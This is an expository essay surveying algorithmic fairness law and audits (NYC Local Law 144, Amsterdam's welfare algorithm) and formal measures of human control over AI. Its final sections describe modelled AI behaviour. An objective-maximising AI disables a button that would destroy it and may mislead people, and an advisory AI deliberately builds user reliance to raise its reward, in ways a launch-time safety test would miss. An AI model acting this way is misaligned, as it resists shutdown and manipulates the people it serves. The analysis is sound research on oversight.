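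Formalizing a goal can reveal a choice that a vague phrase like "preventing hardship" might hide. Suppose a charity wants to prevent evictions and has one grant to give. Family 1 has an 80% risk of eviction, which the grant would lower to 75%. Family 2 has a 30% risk, which the grant would lower to 5%. If the charity wants the fewest evictions, it should help Family 2. If it wants to reduce the risk facing the worst-off family, it should help Family 1. Abebe and co-authors found that two such defensible goals can rank households for subsidies in exactly opposite orders.

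Experts can also use formal work to argue against a plan. The impossibility theorems, for example, show that a better algorithm could not remove every disparity. Computing experts also told the American immigration authorities that no computational method could reliably assess whether a visa applicant would contribute to society, and the government later dropped its plan to use one. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that if critics say only that a surveillance tool doesn't work, developers may improve it, even though a tool that worked perfectly could do more harm.

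Many people who would not read a book about welfare policy will read one about the algorithms that administer it, so work on algorithms can draw attention to the policy. Technical work can also show where better allocation isn't enough. Los Angeles used a ranking system to decide which homeless people got scarce housing. A city report in 2016 drew on that system, and more funding for low-income housing followed. This counts against the idea that a technical fix must always displace a larger reform, though it doesn't establish that the system caused the increase.

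Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, two of whom had also proved the general impossibility theorem, offer a legal defense of algorithms in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). They argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason, or may not know it herself. Statistics often can't settle whether she discriminated either. If a firm has hired 10 people for a job in five years and 20 qualifications might matter, there are too few similar applicants to compare.

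With an algorithm, investigators can examine two programs, a "trainer" that learns from past cases and the "screener" it produces to score new applicants. They can look up which outcome the trainer had to predict and which data it used. They can also change one fact in an applicant's file and run the screener again to see whether the score changes. If a police department trained its system to find officers who make many arrests, for example, the records would show that it chose that goal over finding officers who get along well with residents. A court could then ask the department to justify that choice.

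This partly answers Fazelpour and Lipton's complaint that a gap does not show who is responsible. Kleinberg and colleagues would trace the gap to the chosen outcome, the data supplied, a flaw in the screening rule, or conditions outside the decision, such as unequal schools. Their method also helps when ignoring race does harm. Suppose teachers write Black students weaker recommendation letters than the students deserve. Only an algorithm with access to race can learn that these students do better in college than their letters suggest, and correct for it.

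The benefits depend on rules that require companies to keep the training data and every component of the algorithm, and to let investigators experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Some systems, such as those that place online ads, retrain so quickly that a company may not keep enough records to reconstruct a past decision.

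Kleinberg and colleagues also say that algorithms make people confront trade-offs, such as how far a college would let average first-year grades fall to admit more minority students. Green and Viljoen reply that this clarifies only the choices the model includes. A risk tool can quantify the trade-off between fairness and crime, but not the choice between using the tool and abolishing pretrial detention.

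Both points apply in New York, where Kleinberg and colleagues cite an estimate that better predictions could, in principle, let judges jail 42% fewer people before trial with no increase in crime. Someone who wants to end pretrial detention still has reason to care about a reduction that large. But the estimate assumes that judges follow the rule as written, and Kentucky's experience suggests that they may not.

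### Which objections a better model could meet

The framing and ripple effect traps are mostly faults of particular models. Researchers can measure what judges do with a score and how people change their behavior in response, then include both in the model. This takes data and time, and some human responses will remain too hard to predict, so the better model may not be available when a court has to decide. The portability trap is a fault in how people reuse tools, and developers can reduce it by retesting a tool in each new setting.

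More data would not resolve disputes about responsibility. In 2016, reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighborhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. An analyst could calculate the cost of halving or closing the gap, but not how much of the country's racial inequality one retailer should make up for. Narayanan argues that this question belongs to democratic politics, not scholarship.

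The objection that fairness is contestable also applies to any formal model, since a formula fixes a meaning that people still dispute. Statutes do this too, but democracies accept it partly because voters can replace the legislators who wrote them. The objection is therefore strongest when a vendor controls the formula and the people it affects cannot change it.

Solutionism is partly a problem of who chooses the options. An analyst can compare a risk tool with releasing most defendants by default, and may find that release is better. But someone has to propose that option first, and a company that sells risk tools has little reason to do so.

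## What fairness metrics changed in law and administration

Legislators can write a fairness formula into law instead of letting vendors choose one. American regulators had a simple formula for hiring decades before computer scientists began studying fairness, and New York City later used it in the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Amsterdam's officials chose a definition themselves and tried to build a fair system for screening welfare applications. Outsiders have enough records of both efforts to check what happened.

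### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law forbids employers to treat people worse because of their race or sex. Since 1971, employers can also be liable for discrimination they didn't intend. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a North Carolina company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Far fewer Black people than white people met those requirements, and the company had not shown that the requirements were related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate. Congress wrote this doctrine, called disparate impact, into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also banned race-norming.

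A lawsuit of this kind has three steps. First, the worker must show that a practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A gap in selection rates therefore does not decide the case by itself.

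Federal agencies use the four-fifths rule to decide which gaps deserve attention. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer screens 350 applicants:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 150 |
| Invited to interview | 100 | 54 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 36% |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.72 |

The impact ratio is each group's rate divided by the highest rate, so for women it is 36 / 50 = 0.72. The employer would have to invite six more women to reach 0.8.

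The rule is a loose version of demographic parity that compares acceptance rates rather than rejection rates. If a lenient screen accepts 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio is 0.83 and the employer passes, even though women are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) notes that the federal agency for workplace discrimination calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Employers and developers still have a strong incentive to stay above 0.8, because a lower ratio may attract an investigation.

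### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using it. The final rule from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. It also requires ratios for combinations of the two, such as Black women, which partly addresses fairness gerrymandering.

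But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, explains that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, though other discrimination laws still apply. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies with the law by publishing that number and giving the required notices.

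For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can differ greatly from the share that gets an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The auditor would report a ratio of 480 / 520, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores, and 130 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 70 / 130, or 0.54.

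### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the fall of 2023, as if they were looking for jobs. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, and often found nothing after clicking through well over a dozen pages.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two firms can use identical software and have different duties. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer is complying. Of the 26 firms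 that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse work. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But employers have reason to publish selectively. Fines under the law could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, so a lawyer may advise a client to hide a bad result and risk the fine. In related interviews that Wright and colleagues cite, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Some also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule.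 This evidence is secondhand, but it fits the pattern in the published reports.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a single low ratio places an audit in the 53%, and the 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. The two samples also cover different periods.

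The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city forbids auditors to infer it. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 are Black and the tool rejects them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants is 45 / 150, or 30%, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If it selects them all, the ratio rises to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

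Some audits contained no evidence about real applicants. About one in six reports used "test data", which the city allows when there are too few real cases. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, however the tool treats real people. Even audits based on real applicants could pool records from several employers, which made it hard to learn how any one employer used the tool.

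### What the comptroller found

The city enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. A job seeker can hardly complain about a missing audit if she doesn't know that software screened her, or how much weight the employer gave the result.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software went to the wrong place. The department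 agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

None of these studies shows whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design makes this impossible to determine, because nobody knows which employers use the software or what the unpublished audits contain. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but that doesn't show whether its hiring became fairer. The law's clearest benefit is that it specifies what an audit must contain, so outsiders can check compliance. This allowed the comptroller to find 17 potential violations where the city had found one.

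### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system

Dutch officials had strong reasons to worry about bias. An algorithm the national government used to look for child care benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam was already developing a system called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications investigators should examine. The Pulitzer Center published *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, a 2025 investigation of the system's development by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw. Caseworkers normally make this selection, and more than half of the resulting investigations find nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. The city hoped that Smart Check would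 flag fewer people for investigation and that a larger share of them would have made serious errors.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. It excluded gender, nationality and age, and the developers tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. The city also consulted a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, who persuaded it to use fewer facts but objected to the whole project. In March 2022 the committee wrote that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It asked the city to end the project, but the city went ahead.

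Officials chose a fairness definition that would spread wrongful investigations evenly. They wanted the number of wrongly flagged people, divided by everyone in the group, to be the same across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical account of the investigation, compares this measure with others for the original model:

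| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants, share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Of all applicants, share wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who needed no investigation, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

In the first three rows, non-Dutch applicants fared worse, but in the last, flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The COMPAS dispute involved the same kind of conflict. The city's measure also made the gap look smaller than the false positive rate did. The figures imply that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 53% of the Dutch. Even if the city had lowered the non-Dutch share in the second row to 13.7%, about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would still have been flagged, compared with 26% of their Dutch counterparts.

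To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose caseworkers had marked 40 of 100 people with Western nationalities as worth investigating, and 60 of 100 people with non-Western nationalities. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as five-sixths of a person, both groups have a weighted total of 50 marked people. The unmarked people also total 50 in each group if those with Western nationalities count as five-sixths of a person and the others as 1.25. Nationality then no longer predicts who was marked in the weighted training data.

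In tests on earlier applications, this nearly eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. But the groups differed more than before in how often a flag was wrong, and parents' existing disadvantage increased.

### What the pilot showed

Between June and August 2023 the city ran the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

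Lighthouse Reports has a simple explanation for the excess of flags. More than half of the cases in the training data were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold could have fixed this. The reversal has no such simple explanation, though chance may account for part of it because there were so few applications. The figures themselves are also somewhat uncertain. Privacy law prevented the reporters from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests for them, and it could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

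In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

The welfare recipients' objection had not given officials a reason to stop the pilot, but the metrics did. The committee had argued that the city should not profile applicants at all, and narrowing the gap between groups could not address that objection. If the pilot had produced equal rates and better predictions, the city might have continued it despite the objection.

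The decision also returned applications to caseworkers who were already biased. While developing the model, the city had tested them and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but, according to the Pulitzer Center story, had postponed it several times by June 2025.

### Cases in which someone acted on a disparity

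In a few other cases, people found a disparity and an organization changed or dropped its system. Amazon abandoned a gender-biased résumé screener. British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighborhoods. Rotterdam suspended a welfare fraud algorithm after reporters investigated it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the system ranked people partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. The makers of the hospital software that used cost to measure need also worked on a better measure, but the published study doesn't show that it was used in patient care.

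One of the most technical changes followed a 2022 settlement between Facebook's parent company, Meta, and the Justice Department over housing ads. Meta introduced a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen an ad with everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts delivery to make the two groups more similar in sex and estimated race. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and co-authors tested the system by buying ads. They found that it reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also pointed out that the settlement allowed Meta to level down, closing a gap by showing housing ads less often to the group that had been seeing more of them.

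### Where the law stands

The American federal government has turned against disparate impact, the doctrine behind the four-fifths rule. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws to the extent that they create disparate-impact liability. An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so workers can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves. But Local Law 144 relied partly on employers' fear that federal investigators would act on a bad audit, and the order makes such action less likely.

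Some states have gone further than New York City. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending, but in 2025 legislators postponed the date it would take effect.

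The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and public benefits. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It is therefore too early to tell from the Act whether such duties reduce harm.

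### How much harm the movement prevented

Narayanan judges that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. His main evidence is that he can find few cases in which algorithmic discrimination explains the problem and someone adequately fixed it. He counts Amazon, the British police and, with reservations, Facebook among them. He credits the movement with the public pressure and legal threats that led to these fixes.

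Narayanan argues that in many of the other cases, people mainly lacked a way to challenge a decision. Michigan, for example, falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. A system that falsely accuses one person in ten in every group will pass a bias audit, but a working appeals process could help the people accused. Narayanan thinks organizations resist appeals because they require staff, and saving on staff is a major reason to automate. Getting organizations to fix a statistical disparity has proved easier.

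Narayanan is also concerned about bias audits of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed these audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts job performance. An employer can therefore buy a tool with a good impact ratio and no evidence that it works. He admits that it is hard to test whether such audits make matters worse by delaying deeper reforms.

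Narayanan's verdict fits New York's law well, since the law has produced many impact ratios but no evidence that employers discriminate less. The verdict is harder to assess for individual systems, because a list of public cases leaves out models that developers fixed or dropped before outsiders heard of them, as well as discrimination that nobody detected. So we can't use the list to judge whether the movement did more good than he thinks. Amsterdam is a clearer gain than most of his examples, because officials measured the bias during a limited pilot and stopped before the system could affect many more people. The limits on facial recognition that followed Buolamwini and Gebru's study are another substantial gain.

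Amsterdam and Meta each had the power to change their systems and a strong reason to do it. Amsterdam feared another scandal, and Meta was settling a federal case. New York relied heavily on job seekers to act. An applicant who finds a low impact ratio can apply elsewhere or try to bring a discrimination claim. One who finds no audit can call the city's hotline, but usually can't know whether the law required an audit.

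## Formal measures of collective human control

Welfare recipients had no power to stop Amsterdam's Smart Check project, and none of the city's fairness metrics for the project measured this. Several researchers have tried to measure that kind of power. Some of their measures cover one person's influence, some combine the influence of many people, and some cover whole institutions, such as the economy or the state.

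### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for three areas:

| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's share of national output; AI's share, separate from both labor and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | How much popular content comes mainly from people; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI can persuade people or create new ideologies |
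| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; how far democratic mechanisms still change outcomes |

They also want to track how power in one area turns into power in another, for instance through AI's part in lobbying.

These indicators describe institutions rather than individuals, and they can reveal a change that ordinary measures of prosperity miss. Suppose household spending doubles while the economy grows tenfold because AI systems increasingly buy from one another. Households are richer, but their spending falls from 70% to 14% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment".

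The main objection to measuring how much AI is used is that the amount doesn't show who benefits. A tenants' group might use AI to read planning documents and draft objections, while the planning office uses AI to dismiss objections unread. Both increase AI's role in politics, but only the tenants' use gives residents more influence. Counting human decisions, by contrast, can overstate human control, because a manager who signs whatever the software recommends still counts as a human decision-maker. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helping people from displacing them as an open research question.

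Their indicator of whether democratic mechanisms change outcomes comes closest to measuring control. It is also the hardest to calculate, because it requires estimating what the government would have done if the vote had gone the other way. And more influence may not produce a society that serves people better. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long term, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

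### Measures of one agent's options

The more mathematical measures begin with a single agent, which can be a person or a machine, and ask how much its actions can change. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it means the most information a line can carry. For a single choice, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, write it as

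empowerment = max I(a; s′)

Here, a is the action, s′ is the resulting state, and I is their mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about the resulting state by learning the action. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions.

Someone who can pick any of four doors, each leading to a different room, has 2 bits of empowerment, because 2² = 4. If every door leads to the same room, or to a random one whichever door she picks, she has none. Unreliable control reduces empowerment. If she has two buttons, and each produces its own result 90% of the time and the other button's result 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always worked.

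The calculation doesn't require knowing what she wants, but it ignores how much the options matter to her. A choice among four wall colors is worth 2 bits, and a choice between having surgery and refusing it is worth 1. Heitzig and Potham object that the measure has no clear connection to reaching goals and assumes people make perfect use of their options. An AI system that maximized this measure would offer people as many options as possible, even if they could not consider them all.

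Alexander Turner and co-authors introduced a different measure, called POWER, in 2021 to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power. A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. POWER takes the best result an agent can achieve under each of many possible reward functions and averages them. For example, each outcome's reward might be equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent that can reach only one outcome would then get 0.5 on average, while an agent that can choose among three would get 0.75 because it can pick the best one.

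*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) raises two objections to using POWER for this purpose. First, POWER depends on a probability distribution over what the agent might want, and critics of Turner's theorems argue that the results come mostly from this assumption. Second, POWER counts luck as power. A prince who will be rich whatever he does has high POWER, even if he can't change anything.

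Empowerment and POWER are both defined for a single agent. An analyst can apply them to a whole town by treating its residents as one agent, but this assumes that the residents agree and can act together. Getting them to do so is often the hardest part of collective control.

### Adding up the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham start with the power of individuals and combine it into a measure that gives the most weight to the people with the least power. They designed the measure as an objective for AI systems to pursue. They published an earlier version of the approach in 2025.

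One formal measure of collective human control starts with a person's capability C to reach a particular goal, such as living near her family. C is the probability that she reaches the goal, discounted for time. If she has already reached it, C is 1. Otherwise, C is the average of its possible values at the next step, multiplied by a number slightly below 1 so that delays lower it. The calculation uses a model of how people actually behave, so an option that she would probably misuse adds less to C.

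Her individual power I combines her capabilities for all the goals she might have:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum is over possible goals, so the AI system doesn't need to know which of them she has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, and someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Ignoring delays, the woman with the two unreliable buttons has about 0.7 bits.

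The power of a whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and ξ is a positive number that sets how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one of them has 4 bits and the other has none, P falls to about −0.09. It can't rise above 0 while the second person has no power, however much the first person gains.

A last step combines P over time and across uncertain futures:

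L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ]

Here Pᵤ is the population's power u steps from now, E is the average over possible futures, and γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. Higher values of η penalize periods of very low power more heavily, and higher values of ρ penalize uncertainty.

Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from explicit conditions. For example, everyone must count equally, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total if it doesn't reverse their order. The conditions don't determine the values of ξ, ζ, η and ρ, which can matter a lot. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power and one person loses hers. With ξ = 1, large enough gains for two other people can outweigh her loss. If gains for a million others must never outweigh it, ξ has to be about 20.

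An AI system that pursued this measure would do some welcome things, such as sometimes asking people to confirm an order that might be a mistake and not overwhelming them with options. In one of the paper's models, it would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people can reach more goals with its help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it might mislead people about one another's behavior if false expectations helped them cooperate. They consider it unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the system produces them only when they raise total human power. Someone who thinks control includes being able to get rid of the system will see the disabled button as a loss of control, even though it improves the system's score on the measure.

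Adding up individuals' power can also give odd results for decisions people make together. Suppose 10,000 residents vote on whether to build a library or a pool, and each resident finds the others' votes as unpredictable as coin tosses. One resident's vote hardly matters, so she has about a 50% chance of getting whichever building she wants. With ζ = 2, her capabilities for the two goals add 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the sum. If an AI system always builds the library, she has a 100% chance of getting a library and no chance of a pool, which adds 1. Her measured power is higher under the AI system, although nobody in the town can change its choice.

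Measuring the power of groups to reach shared goals, an alternative that Heitzig and Potham mention, could avoid this problem. A majority that agrees can get either building by voting, so voting adds 2 to the group's sum, while the AI system adds 1. But the analyst then has to decide which groups count and what goals they share.

### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman studies how one person can lose control to an AI adviser that can only talk. Such an adviser may seem safe because the person can always ignore it. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so he stops checking them, and a year later he can't find the route on his own. He still wants to reach the same places, but he has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

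Oberman writes ε for the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. It changes from one round of advice to the next:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(mₜ)(1 − εₜ)

The number δ is the share of her reliance that fades each round, and η(mₜ) is how strongly the message in round t, mₜ, builds reliance, for example by flattering her. (This η is unrelated to the one in Heitzig and Potham's formula.) The factor 1 − εₜ is the part of her behavior that doesn't yet follow the advice. Suppose she follows the advice 20% of the time, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1. In the next round she follows it 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 27% of the time. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, the share of the time she follows the advice approaches two-thirds.

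To measure her power, Oberman asks what she could secure even if the adviser did its worst:

W(x, ε) = max over her policies of min over the adviser's messages of V

V is the total value a person gets by her own standards, starting from situation x, with later value discounted. Her power is the set of values she can be guaranteed, one for each thing she might want, so measuring it requires no assumption about how likely she is to want each thing. If the adviser can recommend anything she could have done by herself, relying more on the adviser never raises any of these guarantees and often lowers them.

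Using the worst case means that even a kind adviser can reduce a person's power. If the adviser always recommends what she would have done anyway, she loses nothing in practice. But if it changed and began giving harmful advice, she would follow it just as often. Oberman connects this with Philip Pettit's view that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere with her at will, even if they never do.

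Oberman also defines an index of loss, which compares what she could have achieved alone at the start with what she can achieve now. It has three parts:

loss = damage already done + guarantees lost − credit for a helpful adviser

With the kind adviser, the last two parts cancel and the index is zero. Whether she has lost control therefore depends on whether control means getting good results or being sure of getting them.

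### Why the sixteenth round matters

Oberman's main example shows when an adviser benefits from building reliance. In each round a person chooses between a hard task that she values and an easy one that she doesn't. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. The adviser steers her toward the easy one and earns a reward equal to her approval. It can either give its most helpful answer or send a message that is slightly less useful but builds reliance.

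The reliance-building message lowers her approval by 0.1 units now and raises her reliance by 1% of the share of her behavior that is still independent. In every later round, reliance adds to her approval proportionally, with full reliance adding 1 unit. Each later round counts 95% as much as the one before. Reliance doesn't fade during a session, but it resets to zero after each one.

If the adviser builds reliance in the first round, it gains 0.01 units in each of the remaining rounds, before discounting. In a session of n rounds, the discounted gain is

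0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

With 15 rounds, this comes to about 0.097, less than the penalty of 0.1, so the best policy is never to build reliance. With 16 rounds, it is about 0.102, so building reliance is better. If the session never ended, the best policy would be to build reliance for 64 rounds, until she followed the advice about 47% of the time. By then, the value she could guarantee in each round would have fallen from 1 to about 0.53.

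A safety test at launch would miss this, because her reliance starts at zero and the adviser's goal is the same in a session of any length. Oberman compares two other safeguards, frequent resets and a cap on reliance. Resets remove the adviser's reason to build reliance, as in the 15-round session. A cap limits how much of her guarantee she can lose, provided something outside the conversation enforces it. Neither undoes earlier damage. If the adviser has already persuaded her to sell her house, she can't recover it by ignoring the adviser afterward.

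The limit a cap provides can also be weak. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, and she can get at most 1 unit per round, she can get at most 10 units in total. A 5% cap on reliance ensures only that she loses no more than 5 of those 10.

The example proves that session length can change an adviser's best policy, but not that real sessions become dangerous after 15 rounds, because Oberman chose the numbers and the result depends on approval rising with reliance. The model also assumes that people either follow advice or act as if they had never heard it. It can't represent a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and chooses a third route, though such a driver may rely heavily on advice without giving up control. It also omits the loss of skills through disuse, which could reduce what a person can do alone even if the adviser never tried to build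 reliance.

All the guarantees concern one person and one adviser. A government might impose the cap on everyone's behalf, but Oberman points out that the officials who enforce it may rely on AI advice too.

### Influence over a particular AI system

Social choice theory studies how to combine people's conflicting preferences into one decision, as a voting rule does. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply it to the control of AI. They treat an AI system as a function:

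f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

X is the request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the system's output. Stakeholders include everyone the system affects, which may mean the general public. The model therefore covers the influence of many people, but only over one AI system.

Their example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find a university course. Education authorities want it to cover both public and private institutions. Parents' associations want it to include scholarships and entry requirements, and eight institutions each want a prominent place in the answers. A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot lists the country's top three computer science degrees. Bachmann and colleagues propose judging such answers by conditions, or axioms, that researchers already use to judge voting rules:

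| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which stakeholder stated which preference. |
| Participation | Stating a preference never gets a stakeholder a worse answer than staying silent. |
| Unanimity | The system never gives an answer if everyone prefers another possible one. |
| Majority | The system never gives an answer if most stakeholders prefer another possible one. |
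| Pareto efficiency | The system never gives an answer if another possible one is better for someone and worse for nobody. |

No chatbot will meet these conditions every time, so Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations. To test participation, an auditor could run 200 student questions with all ten stakeholders' preferences, then run them again leaving out one stakeholder's preferences at a time. That gives 2,000 comparisons. If the omitted stakeholder prefers the answer produced without her preferences in 60 of them, the violation rate is 3%. For unanimity and Pareto efficiency, the auditor could compare the chatbot's answers with those it gives without any stakeholder's preferences.

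A chatbot that ignores everyone can do well on some of these tests. Bachmann and colleagues point out that it satisfies anonymity, since it treats all stakeholders alike. Apart from random variation between answers, it also satisfies participation, because speaking up never changes its answer. It would pass the comparison for unanimity too, because the two answers would be the same. An auditor can detect this chatbot with the other method Bachmann and colleagues propose, which is to sample different possible answers and check whether everyone prefers one of them to the chatbot's answer. This requires knowing the range of possible answers well enough to find the better ones.

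The axioms also apply to one answer at a time, so Bachmann and colleagues add a notion of fairness over time. If the chatbot repeatedly leaves out a university that offers suitable courses, the pattern may be unfair even if each answer is defensible.

Bachmann and colleagues also apply social choice to decisions during development, including which data to use, which values to train into a model and whether to build it at all. For instance, suppose an employer wants software that filters job applications, and the people it affects will accept it only if its bias is low enough. The people affected could vote on which measures of bias to use, then set a minimum for each by taking the median of their proposals. If five groups propose minimum impact ratios of 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, the median is 0.85. It stays at 0.85 if the strictest group demands 1.0 instead, or the most lenient demands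 0.1, so exaggerating gains them nothing. Unlike New York's hiring law, this procedure would produce a binding minimum. Bachmann and colleagues know of no established method for choosing the measures and the minimums together.

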